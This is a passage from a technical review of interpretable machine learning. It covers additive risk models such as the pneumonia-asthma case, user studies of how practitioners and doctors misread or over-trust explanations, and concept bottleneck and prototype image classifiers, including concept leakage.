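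The conversion lowered the AUC by 0.003 for the additive models and by no measurable amount for plain logistic regression. A small loss is expected, because the AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people, and the straight line preserves that order except among people who all end up at 0 or all at 1. For plain logistic regression, though, the AUC had little room to fall on 12 of the 13 Lending Club datasets, where it was already close to chance, at 0.56 or lower. On the Australian and Japanese credit data, where plain logistic regression ranked people well, the conversion lowered its AUC by about 0.003.

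The typical gap between predicted and observed risk grew by about half a percentage point, and the largest gap by about three points. These increases are small, but the additive models already had a typical gap of more than 20 percentage points on most of the datasets. The experiment therefore can't show what the conversion would do to a model whose probabilities started out accurate.

The new weights are faithful only if the bank also uses the straight-line model to make its decisions. If it kept the old model and published the new weights because they were easier to read, they would be a post hoc explanation of the kind Rudin criticises, and risks calculated from them could be wrong by up to seven percentage points.

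### Confidence in charts that people misread

Practitioners more often see a model through software that charts its weights or curves. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use such software. The models predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six participants had charts of an additive model, and the other five had charts from the post hoc method SHAP.

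The researchers prepared six problems like those data scientists often meet. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless analysts sometimes do with missing values. The charts therefore showed a jump in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. The participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

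Log-odds caused trouble here too. One participant knew roughly what log-odds were but did not fully understand the SHAP values. The participant assumed that a popular tool must be showing SHAP values for a reason, and that log-odds might be easier to judge than the prediction itself.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants thought it was ready. This was less common among the more experienced data scientists, so expertise seems to give some protection.

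Participants answered questions about the transparent model's charts more accurately and with less mental effort than questions about the SHAP charts. But reading the charts accurately did not make them suspicious enough. Skirzynski et al. (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, likewise found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much, and that the extent of this overreliance varies between models that seem equally interpretable.

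Some participants made up reasons for the patterns they saw. One thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. An economist might have asked whether the census counts inheritance as income. A machine-learning expert without an economist's knowledge may find almost any pattern plausible.

Practitioners may also lack knowledge closer to their own subject. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten practitioners about a tool that presents a prediction as a sum of pieces of evidence. Most answered the questions successfully but struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities, which describe how common each class is before one looks at the evidence. As with Alice and Bob, a reader cannot tell what a weight does to a probability without knowing the starting point.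 The researchers recommend good tutorials even for experienced users. But Kaur and colleagues had given their participants tutorials, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Experts who did no better

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two ways of showing how inputs combine. The model predicts hourly bicycle rentals, so, like the flat-price model, it is not a classifier. The effect of the hour depends on the type of day, since rentals peak around the commute on working days and around midday on days off.

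The paper's locally additive model has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. The more common kind of additive model has a single curve for the hour and a set of heatmaps, coloured grids that show how the hour interacts with other inputs. A reader has to add the values from the curve and all the grids to see how changing the hour affects the prediction.

Twenty-five people, from novices to experts in machine learning, had to work out how changing the hour would affect each model's prediction and how long the prediction would take to fall by 50 rentals.

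| | Correct with separate curves | Correct with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| 13 advanced users or experts | 17 of 26 answers (65%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| 12 others | 10 of 24 (42%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |

With the heatmaps, people who rated their expertise more highly did no better than the others. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.29) but could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), and the group was too small to rule out a weak benefit. With the separate curves, the experts scored higher. Their training may have helped once they no longer had to add up several grids by eye.

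The order of the questions makes the comparison between the displays less certain. Everyone saw the separate curves first, after a warm-up with a simpler model, and the heatmaps second, so practice would have helped them with the heatmaps and tiredness would have hindered them. Participants also rated their own expertise, and a person who uses heatmaps every day may call themselves an expert without ever having checked whether they read them correctly.

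## A pneumonia risk model checked by doctors

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which adults with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. A simpler system that produced readable rules had learned from similar records that asthma lowers the risk of dying, and the networks had almost certainly learned this too.

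In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe this episode and reanalyze the old data with a type of model that people can read as a set of curves. Their model also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but anyone can see this in its asthma graph, and a doctor can change it.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that asthmatic patients will do well, as long as hospitals keep treating them this way. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would deny asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

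The researchers could have repaired the networks, perhaps by retraining them without the asthma input, but they were more worried about similar mistakes they hadn't found. For instance, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the negative weight and set it to zero or make it positive. On one dataset, this choice lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77.

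### One curve for each input

Logistic regression has a single weight for age, so an extra year adds as much to the log-odds at 30 as at 80. A generalised additive model has a curve for each input instead:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The reader finds the patient's value *xⱼ* on each curve *fⱼ*, reads off the height, and adds the heights to the baseline β₀. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive height means a higher risk than usual. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression.

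Caruana and colleagues built the curves from many small decision trees and repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data to get error bars. Researchers now call a model fitted this way an explainable boosting machine.

The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50. It then rises, slowly at first, and crosses zero at about 70. It reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, then levels off. The curve also has a small jump at 67 and an apparent drop after 100, where there are very few patients.

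Separate curves can't show that age matters differently for people with cancer. The extended model therefore adds terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each pair term is a surface, which the researchers draw as a heatmap. The program fits the single curves first and then looks for pairs that explain what those curves do not. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which the model uses 10. One pair is age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

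A hypothetical 86-year-old woman shows how the terms add up. Her temperature is above 41.5 °C, and her other terms cancel out. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. Her age adds 0.35 and her fever adds at least 1, so her total is about −0.85 and her risk is 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the total is about −1.47 and the risk is 19%.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted another additive model to the pneumonia data, in which a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. That would lower the 86-year-old's predicted risk from 30% to about 26%. The error is modest for one patient, but the model would underestimate the risk for every asthmatic patient.

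### Accuracy, and a model with 4,456 terms

The data cover 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 10.9% died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients of one large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
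|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs had an AUC about 0.014 higher than logistic regression, which means it would correctly rank about 14 more of every 1,000 pairings of a patient who died with one who survived. Much of this lead seems to come from the curves. The logistic regression used age bands and other ranges chosen by medical experts, and when the additive model was given the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The neural network of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so it probably performed about as well as the additive model.

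The readmission model is much harder to read, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues show the six largest terms for one patient with a 93% predicted risk. All six are drugs, mostly for cancer, in doses that suggest aggressive chemotherapy. A doctor can easily see from them what kind of patient this is, but they add up to 1.54, only about a third of the difference between this patient's log-odds and the average. The rest comes from thousands of smaller terms, too many to add by hand.

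Caruana and colleagues write that these six terms triple the odds of readmission. The terms sum to 1.54 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by *e*^1.54, or about 4.7. Even people who build such models can evidently misjudge a sum of log-odds.

### What each reader can see

The asthma graph has two values, yes and no, and "yes" is lower. Caruana and colleagues drew graphs even for such simple inputs because some users are less comfortable with numbers. A lay user can see that asthma lowers the risk score, and may well find this strange because asthma is a lung disease.

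A statistician who checked whether the asthma effect could be due to chance, and knew nothing else about the patients, would have good reason to keep the term. Lengerich and colleagues found that the effect was robust and did not depend on the type of model. Only someone who knows that these patients went straight to intensive care can explain why the term is dangerous.

Interpreting the heart-rate curve took knowledge of both machine learning and medicine. The curve is oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients in that range, while 91% had a recorded heart rate of zero. A machine-learning expert could find this gap without knowing any medicine, but it takes some medical knowledge to recognise that the missing range is roughly the normal one, and that hospitals had apparently entered zero for "normal" or "not measured".

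This case is weaker evidence about doctors than people often assume. When they drew the graph, Caruana and colleagues already knew that asthma appeared to lower the risk, so they were not testing whether a doctor would notice this unprompted. They newly discovered that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it. They again suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was the reason, but left this for further investigation.

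### Removing the asthma term

A doctor can edit the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that "yes" is higher. Because every term averages zero, deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of the predictions. In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a model isn't safe to use on patients unless an expert can understand and edit it, even if it was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95.

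Choosing a replacement for the deleted term is harder. With the term at zero, the model scores an asthmatic patient like anyone else, although Caruana and colleagues say that such patients are at much higher risk outside hospital. So few asthmatic patients went without intensive treatment that nobody can estimate from these records how much higher the risk is, so the doctor has to get a number from another source.

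A test on old data can't confirm that the edit is right either. The asthma patients in the test data had the same special care as those in the training data, so the edited model will probably predict their deaths slightly less well. The edit is right for deciding whom to admit, but it would be wrong for forecasting deaths under a hospital's usual care.

Engineers edit additive models too. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground movement in earthquakes, changes the learned curves without retraining, but only for inputs whose physics is understood. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) first trains a model to be as accurate as possible, then removes or adds terms on expert advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

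### Curves that look like causes

Caruana and colleagues suggest that the age curve may jump at 67 because people who had recently retired changed their insurance or became less active. They also warn that the jump could come from overfitting or from something the hospitals did not record. The curve is faithful in that it shows exactly how the model uses age, but it doesn't show what would happen to a patient if one fact about them changed.

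Lengerich and colleagues found a way to check some of these explanations. They fitted additive models to three generations of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, the latest covering 76,540 hospital stays. In all three, the risk of death rises with the level of sodium in the blood but falls above 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, although their condition was more serious. The latest records also list treatments, which show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150.

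The pattern is similar for creatinine, which is high when kidney function is poor. Risk is highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and falls at higher levels, while the use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. Because the researchers could check the records for this treatment, the evidence is better than a plausible story. It is still only an association, and Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause.

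### Two inputs with one effect between them

Suppose every asthmatic patient in the data wheezed and no other patient did. A model could then put −0.2 on asthma and nothing on wheezing, or the reverse, or −0.1 on each. All three versions would give every patient the same total. A doctor who deleted the asthma term would remove the whole problem from the first version, none of it from the second and half from the third. Real inputs overlap less neatly, but the pneumonia model includes wheezing and chronic lung disease alongside asthma.

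Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) show in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* how much the fitting method can matter. They predicted whether 6,172 defendants in Florida would offend again. One method improves each input's curve in turn, so every input gets a share of the effect. A variant always improves the most useful curve next. The resulting models had AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745, but the first showed an effect of race and the second showed almost none, probably because stronger inputs that correlate with race had absorbed it.

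An auditor who saw only the second model might conclude that race played no part. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread effects over many inputs, whereas Rudin's constraints usually favour few. Models with few inputs are easier to read but can hide the pattern a reader most needs to find.

The shapes of the curves also vary between methods. In one set of intensive-care records, somebody had filled in missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Doctors rarely took this measurement in healthier patients, so the risk drops sharply at exactly 332. The tree-based curves show this drop, but smooth curves called splines can't bend that sharply and are distorted from 300 to 600. But when Chang and colleagues created data in which the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based methods still drew a jump at 225.

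This makes the jump at 67 in the age curve harder to trust, since Caruana and colleagues used trees, and their spline version missed such details. Fitting the model in several ways and comparing the curves would be an easy precaution. The asthma effect passes this check, but that only shows the pattern is in the data.

### Experts who correct a true finding

A doctor may also wrongly change a curve that is right. The high risk for young cancer patients is surprising, and someone in a hurry might redraw it. Caruana and colleagues kept it because they reasoned that these patients probably had childhood cancers that had not been cured. But a plausible explanation is easy to invent. The data scientists who attributed the high incomes of widowed people to inheritance did this, and doctors could do the same to justify keeping a curve or changing it.

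The creatinine curve dips at high levels. A doctor who raised it there would make the model safer for deciding who needs care. But Lengerich and colleagues take the dip as a sign that kidney treatment works, and that patients with somewhat lower levels might benefit from it too. A hospital that kept only the edited version would lose this clue.

The best protection is probably to ask for evidence from outside the model before changing it. For asthma, a hospital can count how many pneumonia patients with asthma went to intensive care. It should also repeat the check from time to time, because practice changes. High blood urea strongly raised the predicted risk in the oldest of the three Boston datasets but had only a small effect in the newest.

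### A newer model from a surgical department

In *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to predict heart damage after surgery. The team was from the University Hospital of Tübingen and included anaesthetists. This damage often causes no symptoms, and doctors find it with a blood test for troponin, a protein from heart muscle. The data covered 9,824 operations, and damage followed 28.5% of them.

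On operations from 2022 and 2023, after the training period, the model had an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.703 for a random forest, 0.698 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. A version of the risk index that anaesthetists commonly use had an AUC of 0.524, hardly better than guessing. According to Sailer and colleagues, using the model would have cut troponin tests by 18.2%.

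They examined the model's curves, and the most important inputs included age, white blood cell count and kidney function. Readers of these curves would need to know how the hospital orders tests. The researchers entered missing laboratory values as −999 so that the model could use the fact that a test was missing. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who worry them, so part of a curve may reflect the doctors' judgement instead of the patient's blood. The data also include only the roughly 3% of surgical stays in which doctors ordered a troponin test after the operation. Sailer and colleagues want further trials, including at other hospitals, before anyone uses the model on patients.

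### How additive models compare now

In *Open your black box classifier*, Lisboa (2023) claims that an interpretable model can represent any black-box classifier for tabular data without loss of performance. The general rankings in *TabArena* (2025) make this hard to accept. They use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. The explainable boosting machine scored 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, and 1,569 for the best method. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five.

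The best models have since moved well ahead of LightGBM. *TabAbax* (2026) gives a later version of the ranking, in which the leader has a rating of 1,957 and LightGBM 1,411. Networks such as TabPFN-3.5, which are trained in advance on many other tables, are near the top. Ratings from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the additive model is presumably further behind the leaders than it was in 2025.

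Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size. In the 2025 results, the best method for each dataset had on average about 14% less error than the explainable boosting machine. If the error is the distance of the AUC from 1, that would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.87. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and likewise found that the loss in performance from using additive models is modest for many uses, and that these models compete best on smaller datasets.

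Medical results are mixed. The additive model performed better in Tübingen, but on the intensive-care records with the filled-in lung values, Chang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.834 for the explainable boosting machine without pairwise terms and 0.860 for a random forest. A hospital has to compare the models on its own patients, and should now include the newer pretrained networks, which neither experiment tested.

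Additive models can also gain accuracy by using more pairs of inputs. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model that uses every pair, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on 300 datasets. For 40 other tasks that involved predicting a number, they removed whole regions from the training data and tested the models on those regions. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM (*p* = 0.006). This might matter for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. But with the 46 pneumonia inputs, a doctor would have to check 1,035 surfaces instead of 10.

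In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that even a few learned surfaces are usually too irregular for practitioners to compare with what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or hollow. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

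## Image classifiers that decide by named concepts or stored examples

Each curve in the pneumonia model belongs to an input that a doctor already understands, such as age or asthma. Even a small photograph consists of some 150,000 numbers, and nobody can say what any one of them contributes to a diagnosis. Researchers have therefore tried to build a readable stage into the neural networks that classify images. A concept bottleneck first scores named features, such as "ulcer", and then classifies the image from those scores alone. A prototype network compares parts of the image with stored pieces of training images and adds up the similarities. People can often follow the final calculation, but experiments suggest that the scores it uses may not measure what they appear to.

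### A photograph turned into a list of features

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the classifier into two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first, *g*, is a neural network that turns the image *x* into a list of concept scores *ĉ*, often between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second, *f*, computes the answer *ŷ* from those scores alone. To train them, the designers need images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

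Suppose that *f* is a logistic regression for skin photographs, with invented weights:

$$\text{log-odds of cancer} = -2 + 2.5 \times \text{ulcer} + 1.5 \times \text{black} - 1 \times \text{scar}$$

For one photograph, *g* gives scores of 0.9 for ulcer, 0.8 for black and 0.1 for scar. The log-odds are 1.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. A dermatologist who sees that the supposed ulcer is a reflection can set its score to 0, and the probability falls to 0.29. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. Post hoc methods can sometimes find a concept inside an ordinary network, but it is unclear how to change only that concept.

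The signs of these weights match those in *SkinCon* (2023), where a linear model treated ulcers and black colour as evidence of cancer and scars as evidence against it. A dermatologist would know where the rule about scars fails, because a cancer can return beside the scar left by its removal.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten features such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features such as wing colour. On an arthritis scale from 0 to 3, the design's typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The best bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers replaced two of the predicted knee features with their true values, the typical error fell to about 0.3. A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by copying the values from the dataset.

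### A woodpecker compared with stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, describe ProtoPNet, a prototype network that Rudin helped to design. It divides a bird photograph into a grid of 49 patches and describes each patch by a list of at least 128 numbers. For each of 200 species it also stores ten prototypes, which are the lists for patches of training photographs. The similarity score for prototype *pⱼ* is:

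$$s_j = \max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here *z* is the list for one patch, ‖*z* − *pⱼ*‖² is its squared distance from the prototype, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The network uses the highest score from any patch in the image. If ε is 0.0001, identical lists give a score of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

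Chen and colleagues show how the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scores 6.499 against a stored head of that species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing. With a weight of 1 each, the value at the start of training, these scores add 10.9 points to the total for red-bellied woodpecker. The network adds the contributions of the other stored examples, does the same for every other species, and picks the species with the highest total. On cropped photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same type.

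Chen and colleagues call this a transparent reasoning process because the comparisons it shows are the ones that determine the answer. A reader can easily check the addition and see which patches match, but not why they match, because the distances are between lists of unnamed numbers from a neural network. Sokol and Vogt use a similar list, an embedding, as their example of an unreadable input.

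### Twelve skin specialists with sliders

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people make the corrections that Koh and colleagues had only simulated. In one experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth.

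Participants got a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model, which classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. They saw the model's scores for 22 features and could change any score with a slider, which updated its classification. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a score.

Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, making 93 changes. The feature scores stayed as accurate or became more accurate, so the experts seem to have corrected them reasonably well. But the model's diagnoses did not generally improve, and they got worse as the number of changes grew. Only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis.

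The doctors' own diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time (78.6% for those who used the sliders and 78.0% for the others). Doctors with saliency maps scored 81.7% and those without scored 75.0%, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Everyone saw the feature scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped.

Participants agreed with the model's initial verdict on 82% of images where they left the sliders alone and 66% of those where they moved them. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders help people match their trust to the model's actual accuracy of 70%. A simpler explanation is that doctors move the sliders when they already doubt the verdict.

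Experience made some difference to how people rated the explanations. On a questionnaire where 0.68 is an average score, participants who strongly agreed that they could diagnose skin disease from images gave 0.71, and those who agreed less strongly gave 0.64. The more confident group also found fewer inconsistencies between explanations (3.3 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but was less inclined to say that it could understand them without support (3.3 against 4.0). Each group had only about half a dozen people, so one or two answers could account for these differences.

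### Blackjack players with the same tools

The experiment with lay people used a different task, so it can't show how a patient would interpret the skin model. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model that identified concepts from pictures of the cards. The concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Anyone who knows the rules can check these, whereas checking a skin photograph for telangiectasia (visible, widened blood vessels) takes training.

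Each person played one game alone and 14 with a model. Some had an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing. Others had one that chose it 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. The table shows how often people themselves chose the best move.

| What the player had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
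|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concept scores | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Advice, scores and sliders, but made no changes | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Advice, scores and sliders, and made changes | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Concept scores improved people's moves (*p* = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Adding sliders did not significantly improve them further, and fewer than half of the people who had sliders used them. Even the best group would have done better by copying the accurate model every time. In the one game without the model, people chose the best move 74.4% of the time, but this was always the first game, so some of the later improvement may come from practice.

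With the inaccurate model, players' changes left the concept scores at least as accurate as before, and the model's advice improved or stayed the same. The accurate model needed almost no correction, and changes tended to make its advice worse. Some of these changes were probably experiments. Furby and colleagues classify 160 of the players' 243 changes as exploration, for example because someone moved the same slider back and forth.

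Correct concepts may have helped more in Blackjack because the cards almost completely determine the best move, whereas a list of 22 skin features doesn't settle whether a growth is a melanoma. Furby and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the model weights the concepts differently than a person would.

Players also rated the explanations, but their answers give reason to doubt such ratings. Players who saw the accurate model's advice with no explanation gave a score of 0.74, nearly as high as the top score in any group, 0.78.

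### A larger test with dermatologists

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison missing from the expert experiment. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only a model's verdict, then also with named features and the regions where they appeared. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

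The gain is small, and the order of the two rounds may explain part of it, because everyone had already seen the images once before they saw the explanations. The model is also a doubtful example of a bottleneck. To make it more accurate on new images, Chanda and colleagues gave it an extra output layer for the diagnosis and trained that layer partly on images without feature labels. A dermatologist who reads the features therefore can't be sure that the diagnosis depends only on them.

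### Similarities that people do not see

Prototype networks should be easier for lay users, who can compare two bird heads without knowing any technical terms. This works only if the network's similarity scores agree with people's judgments of which patches look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by altering images and judging the resulting matches by eye, without recruiting participants.

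Researchers added noise to bird photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to see. In one example, a prototype (a stored example) of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head, although the network still classified the species correctly. For 200 correctly classified photographs, the researchers tried to move the best match for any of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

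A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more relevant in practice, because few bird photographs contain noise designed to mislead a network. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The networks were right on 80% to 82% of test photographs with the same compression, but on only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed versions. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression to recognise species, while the explanations still showed matching parts of birds. A hospital could have the same problem if its scans of sick and healthy patients came from different machines.

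*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested prototype networks and other methods on 950 people recruited online. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's matched patches had to decide whether its prediction was right. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. Their ratings of how similar the patches looked were not significantly related to the network's similarity scores.

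In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on the matches failed to reject most of the wrong predictions. They could still tell right from wrong to some extent, and when they had to pick the correct prediction from four, they did so 54.5% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong, and the result is often cited this way. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the trust. Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, because the researchers had hidden the species names to stop people relying on what they knew about birds.

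ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, did worse. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly, so they understood how trees work. But they picked the correct prediction out of four only 33.8% of the time, and their similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's. The researchers had reduced the task to the tree's last two decisions because a full tree, with 511 decisions, overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

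### Better prototypes since then

Later tests confirm the problem and show some progress. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared prototypes with their matched patches in 1,984 pairs. They judged 40% of ProtoPNet's pairs conceptually close, and only 43% of the best method's. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) illustrates each prototype with several patches to show what they have in common. Users were right 62% of the time with this version and 52% with ProtoPNet, which was not reliably better than guessing.

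Newer networks start from large image models trained without labels. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) assigns each part of an image to one of 1,024 learned visual concepts. In a test of these concepts, 120 people saw examples of a concept and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two other methods. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, the model was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the image model it was built on.

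This is good evidence that people can recognise the concepts more often than not. It doesn't show whether they can spot a wrong prediction, which was the harder task in *HIVE*. Pardyl and colleagues also warn that a concept can look coherent and still carry misleading correlations from the training data.

### A score that carries more than its name

In a concept bottleneck, leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a network gives every ulcerated melanoma an ulcer score of 0.95 and every harmless ulcerated growth a score of 0.75. Both scores mean "ulcer present", so a test of concept accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 would show no errors. But a classifier with a cut-off of 0.85 can use the same score to separate the melanomas from the harmless growths, which nobody could do from the presence of an ulcer alone.

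A dermatologist sees an obvious ulcer on one of the harmless growths and correctly raises the ulcer score from 0.75 to 1, but the model then labels the growth a melanoma. Leakage is therefore one possible reason why the skin specialists improved the concept scores but not the model's diagnoses, although Furby and colleagues did not measure it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition:

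$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*I* is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A concept leaks if its score *Ĉᵢ* contains more information about the answer *Y* than its true label *Cᵢ* does. If half of the ulcerated growths in the example are melanomas, knowing that a growth has an ulcer leaves a 50% chance of melanoma, while knowing the score determines the diagnosis. A score can also leak information about a different concept, for instance if the "ulcer" score rises whenever the growth is black.

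*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that recognised men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage like this doesn't make a model's answers less accurate, so it is easy to miss. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that, with leakage, users can't read a concept's score as the probability that the concept is present.

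The label gives the reader false confidence here. Someone who sees "ulcer = 0.95" has no reason to suspect that they don't understand the value, which they would know if it were written "*z*₁₇ = 0.95".

### Can better training stop the leak?

Designers of concept bottlenecks can reply that leakage comes from how people train them. Koh and colleagues trained some of their models by minimising both kinds of error together:

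$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

*L_Y* measures the error in the answer, *L_C* measures the error in each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. If λ is small, the network can distort a concept score if that improves the answer. With λ at 0.01, replacing the knee model's concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse.

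One remedy is to train *f* on the true yes-or-no labels, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. For the birds, this raised the error to 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training, though some of joint training's advantage may have come from leakage. Another remedy is to pass on only yes or no when the model is in use, which removes the difference between 0.75 and 0.95. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* finds that this reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. For example, a network could still wrongly tick "scar" mainly for harmless growths.

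*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a newer design that showed no sign of leakage in two tests. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or the answer. If a model trained on them still classifies well, the information must be getting through some other way. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true concept values, which lowers the accuracy of a model that relies on anything else. A "label-free" bottleneck, which does without human concept labels, leaked strongly. Leakage therefore seems fixable when complete concept labels are available, though this evidence comes from the model's designers.

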